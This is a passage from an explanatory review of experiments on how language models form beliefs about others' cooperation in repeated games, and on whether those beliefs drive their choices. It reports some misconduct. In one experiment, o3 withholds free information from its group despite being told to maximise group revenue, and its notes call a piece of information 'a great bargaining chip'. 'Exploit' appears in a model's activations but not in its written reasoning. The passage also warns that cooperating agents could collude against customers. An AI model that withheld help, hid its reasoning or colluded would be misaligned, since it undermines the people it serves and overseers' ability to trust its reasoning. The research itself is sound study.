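In a second test, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions of the later words changed. In the example from round 14, deleting the sentence about the opponent's steady cooperation changed the predictions for the later sentences in which the belief settled. But the researchers left the other sentences in place and did not let the model write a new ending, so the test does not show that its final choice would have changed.

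An accurate belief also matters more against some opponents than others. The model identified the random opponent only 26 per cent of the time, yet it gave defection, the best move against that opponent, an average probability of 87 per cent. The model tended to defect when it was unsure.

### When tit-for-tat looks like constant defection

Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made the model's play worse. Cooperating was the best move, but the model's probability of cooperating fell from 71 per cent before it wrote anything to 35 per cent at the end of its reasoning. The average probability it assigned to the opponent playing tit-for-tat also fell, from 56 per cent in the first ten rounds to 43 per cent in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55 to 73 per cent. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly identified its opponent as one that always defects.

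After a mutual defection, tit-for-tat defects, so a player who expects defection on the next move is right rather than cynical. The player's mistake is about how the opponent would respond to cooperation, and Kelley and Stahelski's competitors made the same one.

The model's error is partly understandable because it can see only ten rounds. If all ten are mutual defections, the history fits tit-for-tat, a constant defector and a grim player equally well. A player who initially thought these three equally likely would still give each a probability of one third.

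Even then, the model should have tested its opponent. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so a player who keeps defecting against an opponent who also defects expects 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3 points, over the rest of the game. Suppose it instead cooperates once, defects in the next round, and watches what the opponent does in that round. Against a constant defector or an already provoked grim player, this costs one point. A tit-for-tat player would return the cooperation and so reveal itself. The model would then earn 0, 5 and 0 in the first three rounds, cooperating in the third to make peace, and 3 in every round after that. Allowing for the chance that the game ends, the expected total is

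0.7 × 5 + 3 × (0.7³/0.3) = 6.9 points

The test therefore gains about 3.6 points against tit-for-tat and loses 1 point against the others. It is worth making if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above 22 per cent, and on a fair reading of the history that chance is 33 per cent.

The short memory also cannot explain errors early in the game. The prompt still showed tit-for-tat's opening cooperation in round 11, which is enough to rule out a constant defector. In round 10 of one game, the model had correctly identified the opponent as tit-for-tat, then abandoned that answer after rereading one of its own old defections. In 95 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the right one had appeared earlier in the reasoning. This switch away from the correct answer seems to combine reasonable doubt, misreading of the history and too little willingness to test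 the opponent.

### What activations add to stated beliefs

Measuring the probabilities of answer letters still requires asking the model a question. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) instead trained probes, simple linear formulas that estimate a hidden fact about the game from the model's activations just before it chooses. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-player games with random payoffs, a form of poker, and a word game about finding an impostor. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' statements.

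A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the probe might be doing some of the inference itself. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of formula on the facts in the prompt instead of the activations. This formula stayed near chance on harder questions, such as which type of opponent the model faced, but it was nearly as accurate as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action. That estimate is close to a count of past moves, and it is the one most like a forecast of cooperation.

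In the repeated games, Llama's decoded beliefs about the opponent's type at first moved about as much as probability theory requires, but they responded too little to evidence as the game went on. The Zurich students also updated slowly, but one rule described their updating throughout, so Llama resembled them only partly.

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the models would have earned by choosing the best action given their decoded beliefs. The models would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games, and Llama would have achieved 96 per cent of the possible improvement. The researchers conclude that models fail to turn beliefs into good choices, and they found the same gap between beliefs and choices when they used the models' stated beliefs.

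Much of this gap may have little to do with beliefs. When all the payoffs are random, half of all games have one action that is better for the player whatever the opponent does. The game in the paper's sample prompt is one of these. A model that chooses the worse action in such a game has failed to use the payoffs. The models also favoured the action labelled A. They often gave A a probability above 90 per cent when it was the best action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

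The DeepSeek experiment used another tool to decode likely output words from the model's intermediate layers. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in these layers 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote it. In 74 per cent of rounds, "exploit" or related words appeared in the activations but never in the written reasoning. The threshold was low, since a word counted if it ranked among the top 20 candidates at any point. The words were most common against the random opponent and the constant cooperator, the easiest to exploit, so they may not reflect a fear of being exploited.

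### Changing the belief to see whether the choice changes

An experimenter has to change a belief to show that it influences a choice. Sobotka and colleagues did so by steering, which means adding numbers to the model's activations in the direction the probe had identified. In about 70 per cent of trials in the repeated games, steering moved the models' choices towards those they made when the new belief was true, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt had a stronger effect on choices but did not consistently raise payoffs.

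Steering may be weak because the belief has little influence on the model's choices, or because the probe found only part of what the model uses. The researchers reply that in either case accurate information is available and the model does not use it fully. That is fair, but it does not show that the model ignores its beliefs.

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) changed models' beliefs through the prompt. The models played characters in a trust game who decided how much of $10 to send to a partner. The beliefs were about the characters, such as whether older people trust more, not about whether the partner would return money. The researchers asked each model to rank groups of people by trust, then had it play 50 characters and compared its ranking with the amounts sent.

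Giving a model its own ranking before play raised the correlation between ranking and play from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 2 27B, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0. When the researchers supplied a slightly altered ranking, no model's play correlated with it above 0.30. The Llama models' play therefore followed beliefs they had stated themselves, but mostly not beliefs the researchers supplied. The evidence is rough because the correlations are medians over nine traits, and a trait with only two groups can give only +1 or −1. In a separate test over six rounds, most models forecast their own play less accurately the further ahead the forecast went.

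Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting how people behave and acting as they do. Models predicted the direction of effects from 30 social experiments, then simulated the participants. The best model scored 0.847 for getting the direction right when predicting, but only 0.453 when simulating.

The best evidence on cooperation itself comes from the strategy method. The largest Qwen 2.5 model in Teo's experiments gave more when the prompt stated that others gave more, so an expectation supplied in the prompt does affect its choice. The model's own forecast might have less influence. An experimenter could test this by asking models for a forecast and a contribution, telling half of them the true rate of cooperation, and asking all of them for both again.

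### Whether stated beliefs are beliefs at all

A sceptic could argue that a stated belief is only text produced on request, since a model will supply a plausible number for almost any question. Some stated beliefs are clearly unstable. For example, GPT-4o's forecast of cooperation after a defection changed when the instructions did. Joshi cites a study of another game in which a model changed its answer 34.8 per cent of the time when asked again from exactly the same point. Sobotka and colleagues add that models often give plausible accounts of themselves that have no causal connection with their computations.

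Probing and deletion partly answer this objection. Probing shows that the activations contain information about opponents even when no one has asked for it, and deletion shows that later reasoning depends on earlier sentences about the opponent. In the games of de Melo and colleagues, several models' ratings also rose and fell with their cooperation. Economists could treat a stated number as a belief if it responded to evidence and correcting it changed the choice, whether or not philosophers would call it a belief. Each method tests only part of this requirement.

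| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a forecast | The size and direction of the stated error | Whether the forecast affects the choice |
| Inferring a belief from choices | Which expectation would justify them, given the player's goals | Whether the player has any expectation |
| Asking after each sentence | Whether belief or choice settles first | Whether one causes the other |
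| Deleting a sentence | Whether later text depends on it | Whether the final choice would change |
| Probing activations | What information is available | Whether the model uses it |
| Steering activations | Whether changing them in one direction affects the choice | Whether a weak effect is the fault of the probe |
| Stating a belief in the prompt | Whether supplied information affects the choice | Whether the model's own forecast does too |

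Probes can also hide a model's optimism. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract, and they train the probes on the true answers. If a model's activations always represented others as ten points more cooperative than they were, the trained probe would subtract those ten points, and the measurement would show no optimism. An experimenter could instead train the probe on prompts that state how often others will cooperate, whether or not the figure is true, and then apply it to games where the model has to form its own expectation.

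## How belief errors change cooperation among AI systems

If language models expect too little of one another, a group of them could fail to cooperate even when every member would gain from it. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Models misjudge how much others will cooperate.
2. A model's choice depends on that judgement.
3. In the game at hand, cooperating is the better reply when a player expects the others to cooperate.
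4. The misjudgement is large enough to change the choice.

The first premise is better supported for forecasts about people than for forecasts about other models, which hardly anyone has checked. The second premise is true of some models in some games. In the last rounds of de Melo and colleagues' games, for example, Gemini 3 Flash's choices followed its expectations, but GPT-5.2's did not. The third and fourth premises depend on the payoffs, so they can be settled by arithmetic.

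### Games where expectations matter

The third premise fails in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a player who wants only points should defect whatever it expects the other player to do. A mistaken expectation can affect cooperation there only if the player has another reason to cooperate, such as wanting to match others or believing that a similar player will make the same choice.

Belief errors can change cooperation in Skyrms's stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 4 points, a hare is worth 3, and hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 75 per cent likely to join in. Suppose 90 per cent of a population hunts stag, so that hunting stag earns 3.6 points on average. A player who puts the rate at 70 per cent expects only 2.8 points from stag and takes the hare. If everyone makes this mistake, nobody hunts stag. A player who puts the rate at 80 per cent, an error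 half as large, still expects 3.2 points and hunts stag.

In larger groups, the threshold depends on how many hunters the group needs. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of up to five models played a stag hunt in which stag gives 4 if enough players choose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always gives 2. Stag is the better choice if the hunt has a better than even chance of success. The table gives the thresholds for a group of five, assuming the other four players choose independently.

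| Stag hunters needed | Lowest expected share of others hunting stag (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 39 |
| 4 | 61 |
| 5 | 84 |

If the true rate is 90 per cent and a player believes it is 70 per cent, the error changes the player's choice only when the hunt needs all five.

The models' choices roughly fitted these thresholds. The players announced their choices in turn, so later players could see earlier reports. Liu and colleagues estimated each player's expectation from those reports and compared it with the threshold. This rule matched 83 to 85 per cent of 2,852 choices, depending on how the estimate treated earlier rounds, but only about 62 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's. The models usually chose stag when few reports were false, so always predicting stag might also have scored well. Better evidence is that players who had seen only stag reports were about 50 percentage points more likely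 to choose stag than players who had seen none. The researchers did not ask the models for forecasts, so the models may have followed the others without forming any expectation.

### How small errors accumulate

In a public goods game, players can cooperate partially, and small errors can build up over several rounds. Suppose a group of conditional cooperators gives 0.60 of its tokens in one round. Each member gives exactly what it expects the others to give, but always expects 0.05 less than they last gave. Everyone gives 0.55 in the next round, then 0.50, and after ten such drops, 0.10. If they had expected each round to repeat the last, they would have kept giving 0.60.

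Their cynicism looks justified throughout the decline. They expect 0.55 and the others give 0.55, so the measured belief error is zero in every round. By the end, a newcomer who studied the record would have good reason to expect the others to give very little.

The collapse requires players to match their expectations one for one. Suppose instead that a player gives

0.60 + s × (expected contribution − 0.60)

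where s is how much more the player gives for each extra unit it expects. With the same downward bias of 0.05, contributions eventually fall by 0.05 × s/(1 − s) and then stop. The table uses slopes close to those of the players discussed earlier.

| Slope s | Contribution after ten rounds | Eventual contribution | Eventual belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (Zurich students) | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
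| 0.6 (largest Qwen 2.5 model) | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 (rough estimate for Hu and colleagues' models) | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 1 (exact matching) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The same bias does far more damage when players respond strongly to their expectations. It is also hardest to detect in the group it damages most, because players in that group fully adjust their behaviour to their forecasts.

Contributions would decline among slightly cynical players who match what they expect others to give, but also among optimists who give less than they expect from others, like the Zurich students. So the decline in Hu and colleagues' groups without programmed givers is not in itself evidence of cynicism. If the players were optimists of this kind, correcting their beliefs would speed up the decline.

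### When optimism pays

Optimism can be self-fulfilling too. If the exact matchers always expect 0.05 more than the last round's contribution, their contributions rise from 0.60 to full cooperation in eight rounds. In the stag hunt, suppose 60 per cent of players hunt stag and one player thinks 80 per cent do. That player hunts stag and earns an average of 2.4 points, when hunting hare would have earned 3. If all the players share the error, they all hunt stag and get 4 each.

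A mistaken optimist loses much less by retaliating than by continuing to cooperate. In Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a trigger player, who cooperates until the other player defects, expects to earn one point less against a constant defector than by always defecting. A player who keeps cooperating expects to earn 2.5 points less and lets the defector earn 10.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies that four recent models had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative strategies were hard to exploit. Those written by GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 1.07 points a round against its aggressive strategies, which averaged 1.08. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of twelve players in which successful types spread until only one type remained. When the types started in equal numbers, the cooperative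 type won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the aggressive type won 2 to 27 per cent of runs.

Cooperative strategies did worse when eight of the twelve players started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves were random errors. The aggressive type won 52 to 77 per cent of runs across the 12 combinations. Because it started with two thirds of the population, it would have won about 67 per cent even if neither type had an advantage, and it exceeded that figure in only three combinations. These conditions therefore removed most of the cooperative strategies' advantage but gave aggressive strategies little advantage of their own.

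Optimism lowers payoffs more when players don't respond to bad results. In some of Liu and colleagues' stag hunts, a program secretly reversed certain players' choices. The other players saw the reversed choices, which also determined the payoffs. When the program did this to four players in a group of five that needed three stag hunters, the hunt succeeded only 12 per cent of the time. The players' original choices would have succeeded 78 per cent of the time, which means that many players kept choosing stag despite the failures. The players whose choices weren't reversed earned an average of 1.44 points, less than the 2 points that hare guarantees. The prompt may have encouraged players to persist by giving them the goal of helping the group reach the best outcome.

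Confidence that others will cooperate can also lead a model to exploit them. In one game from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the model cooperated with a constant cooperator for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. With 5 points for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation, it finished with 136 points and its opponent with 21. The model had no reason to cooperate with an opponent that would never retaliate. In a repeated dilemma, optimism supports cooperation only if the player expects others' cooperation to depend on its own.

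People outside a group of AI systems may prefer the systems to be cynical about each other's cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *CoopEval* that cooperating agents could collude at others' expense. For example, two models setting prices for rival shops would probably charge customers less if each expected the other to undercut it.

### Defection without a belief error

Current models often defect for reasons unrelated to misjudging others. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four one-shot games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma, in which two players name prices and the player with the lower price wins a bonus. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in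 the public goods game. The other models nearly always defected.

Each model's instructions were to maximise its own points, so defection was the correct play in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game and is not evidence of what the models expected other players to do.

Beliefs matter to the first player's choice in the trust game. Investing earns it 10 points if the second player shares and 0 otherwise, while keeping the money earns it 6 if the second player would have shared and 4 if not. Investing therefore earns more on average if the chance of sharing is above one half. But the second player always earns more by not sharing and has the same instruction to maximise its own points, so a first player that refuses to invest in such an opponent has usually predicted it correctly.

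The researchers also included a stag hunt, a game in which neither player is tempted to exploit the other. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 still regularly failed to choose stag. A belief error could explain this if the models expected the other player to choose hare, but they may instead have misunderstood the game. The researchers did not ask them to predict the other player's choice.

In an earlier experiment, one model chose to free-ride even though it was not especially cynical. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens per round. In every round, each player also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Non-reasoning models gave 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models gave 5.4 to 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini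 gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of cases. In one quoted passage of reasoning, o1-mini noted that others had given about 10 tokens and decided to give none, to maximise its own payoff. If it expected them to give 10 again, its strategic deviation was −10 tokens, and any belief error would have been irrelevant to its choice.

The quotation is only one example, and not all the reasoning models free-rode. At its medium setting, o3-mini never gave 5 tokens or fewer. The non-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash also defected in Tewolde and colleagues' games, so defection doesn't require a reasoning model.

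### Supplying a favourable belief

Telling models to expect cooperation should be enough to produce it in a repeated dilemma if low expectations were the only obstacle. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tried this with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and told each player to expect the other to follow it closely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the strategy was to cooperate, punish an unprovoked defection for three rounds and then forgive.

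Kang compared three ways of choosing a move. In the first, the model chose directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then responded to that prediction. The third method used the model to identify the opponent's likely strategy, then simulated how the game would continue under different plans and chose the best one. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and the table shows how often players were on the cooperative path in rounds 190 to 200.

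| Method | Prisoner's dilemma (%) | Four other games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 0 | 0 |
| Predict the next move, then reply | 0 | 0 |
| Identify a strategy, then plan ahead | 99.5 | 99.5–100 |

The second method fails because a player who expects cooperation in the next round and looks no further should defect. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 5 for successful defection, 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −5 for being exploited, so defecting against a cooperator earns 2 more points than cooperating. A player who looks further ahead should cooperate, because gaining those 2 points now means losing at least 3 points in each of the next three rounds.

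So a favourable belief about the other player's next move is not enough to sustain cooperation. The player must also expect the other to reward cooperation or punish defection, and must take that into account when choosing a move. The experiment is weaker evidence about what models can do unaided, because the third method added simulations that did much of the planning. All three methods used the same favourable prompt, so comparing them does not show how much the prompt contributed to the third method's success.

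### Withholding help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the dilemma. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete their tasks. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept a copy. The researchers prompted every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Over 20 rounds, OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative program, compared with 50 per cent for the weaker o3-mini and 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

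Yadav and colleagues tested whether o3 was unable or unwilling to cooperate by automating one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it knew how to ask for information and finish tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 per cent. The researchers conclude that o3 withheld information. Its private notes support this conclusion, since 39 per cent contained language about withholding or leverage, and in one o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

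The same test is harder to interpret for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when a program made the requests, even though it had answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary runs. The automatic requests may have changed the task in another way, such as by giving the agents too many messages to handle.

An agent that wants the group to do well should send every piece, whatever it expects in return. If agents help only those they expect to help them, low expectations can stall the group, with each agent waiting for another to go first. Some of o3's notes fit this account. But in one of them, o3 also planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could "retain what I need". This plan misunderstands the rules, because senders never lose what they send.

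A small bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Explicit instructions to request, send and submit everything promptly raised it by 83 per cent. Hiding the other agents' earnings raised o3's output by 22 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent. None of these changes corrected the models' forecasts of others' cooperation, and the researchers didn't ask for forecasts, so the results cannot show how much of the withholding came from low expectations.

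### What people expect of models

In mixed groups, people's beliefs about models matter as well as models' beliefs about people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play the beauty contest in groups of three, with two thirds of the average as the target. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero was 4 per cent against students and 15 per cent against the models.

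Eleven students chose zero against the models. Six said the models would reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. Because every student played against people first, some may have learned to choose lower numbers with practice. When the researchers left out the session in which the matching game against people came first, the difference in averages was no longer statistically significant.

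Both models chose 50, so the students who chose zero were badly wrong about their opponents, but they still won. With choices of 50, 50 and 0, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any choice below 50 would have won. A large belief error therefore need not hurt a player's result if it leads to a choice that also works against the real opponents.

A person who makes the same error in Tewolde and colleagues' trust game, expecting a model to share, will invest and get nothing back if the model keeps the money. Models can make the opposite mistake about people, as o3-mini did when it expected hardly anyone to return cooperation. If a trusting person and a cynical model play a stag hunt, the person hunts stag alone and gets nothing, while the model passes up a stag it could have shared.

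### Correcting beliefs and showing past behaviour

Giving players accurate information about one another restores cooperation only if they are too cynical and the correction takes them past the threshold for cooperating. Correcting optimists can make them stop cooperating. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a player who expects 80 per cent of others to hunt stag will switch to hare on learning that only 60 per cent do. Correcting people's beliefs about others' support for climate action raised donations, but in that case people had underestimated support that was in fact high. Where cooperation has already collapsed, accurate information about current behaviour only confirms players' low expectations, so they would need to learn how others would respond if cooperation resumed.

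Showing players each other's past behaviour can have similar effects. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four repeated dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the prompt showed. The models often defected with no history, and showing two rounds usually increased cooperation. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time with two rounds of history and 21 per cent with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or above.

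One reason a longer history can reduce cooperation is that it includes older defections. A player that defects whenever it sees a defection in its history will cooperate again after two rounds if the history covers two rounds, but only after 80 if it covers 80. To test whether prompt length was the cause, the researchers replaced the real record with an invented cooperative one of the same length, and much of the cooperation returned. This is consistent with models forming low expectations from a bad record, but they could also have copied the pattern in the record.

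The researchers put more weight on a loss of forward-looking reasoning. They trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences from the public goods game. After this training, its cooperation with 80 rounds of history rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. However, 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may also have simply learned to cooperate.

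### Agreements that make beliefs matter less

A designer can change the game so that players depend less on predicting each other, rather than improve their predictions. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to do this. With repetition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players changed partners but saw each new partner's record. One version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, players could delegate to a mediator that played for them according to a published plan. With contracts, binding payments between players depended on their actions.

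In their prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, a contract can remove the need for trust. If anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does, so neither player has to predict the other's move.

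A mediator can achieve nearly the same result by cooperating for both players if both delegate and defecting for anyone who delegates alone. A player who delegates then earns 2 points, instead of the 1 from defecting, if the other player also delegates, and otherwise earns the same as by defecting.

Even in a repeated game, a player needs some optimism to cooperate. A trigger player expects 10 points against another trigger player and 4 against a constant defector. A player who always defects expects 7 and 5 against the same opponents. The trigger strategy is therefore better only if the chance of meeting another trigger player is above 25 per cent.

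The table compares these requirements with the results across all four games. The last two columns are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The second column follows from the payoffs above and does not come from Tewolde and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Chance of a cooperative partner needed in the prisoner's dilemma | Average payoff, all six models | After models that score poorly drop out |
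|---|---|---|---|
| None | No chance is high enough | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer records | Depends on future partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | Depends on future partners | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | Above 25% | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | Any | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Any | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The arrangements that required the least trust worked best. Beliefs may explain this ranking, but the arrangements also differ in how hard they are to understand. The models' reasoning under the reputation arrangement gives some support to the belief explanation, since they mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58 per cent of decisions. They also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. Cooperation was lower in the version with longer records.

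The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. This selection removes the few cooperators when there is no arrangement to support cooperation, but with repetition, a mediator or a contract, it mainly removes models that use the arrangement poorly. For example, GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

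Contracts brought large gains overall, but the models did not benefit equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The models wrote and voted on the contracts themselves, and some proposals failed to make cooperation worthwhile.

A contract also works only if the players accept it and someone enforces it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each arrangement can support full cooperation, provided that, where play is repeated, the chance of further rounds is high enough. But they note that it is also an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect, so agents that expect the others to refuse may have no reason to sign.
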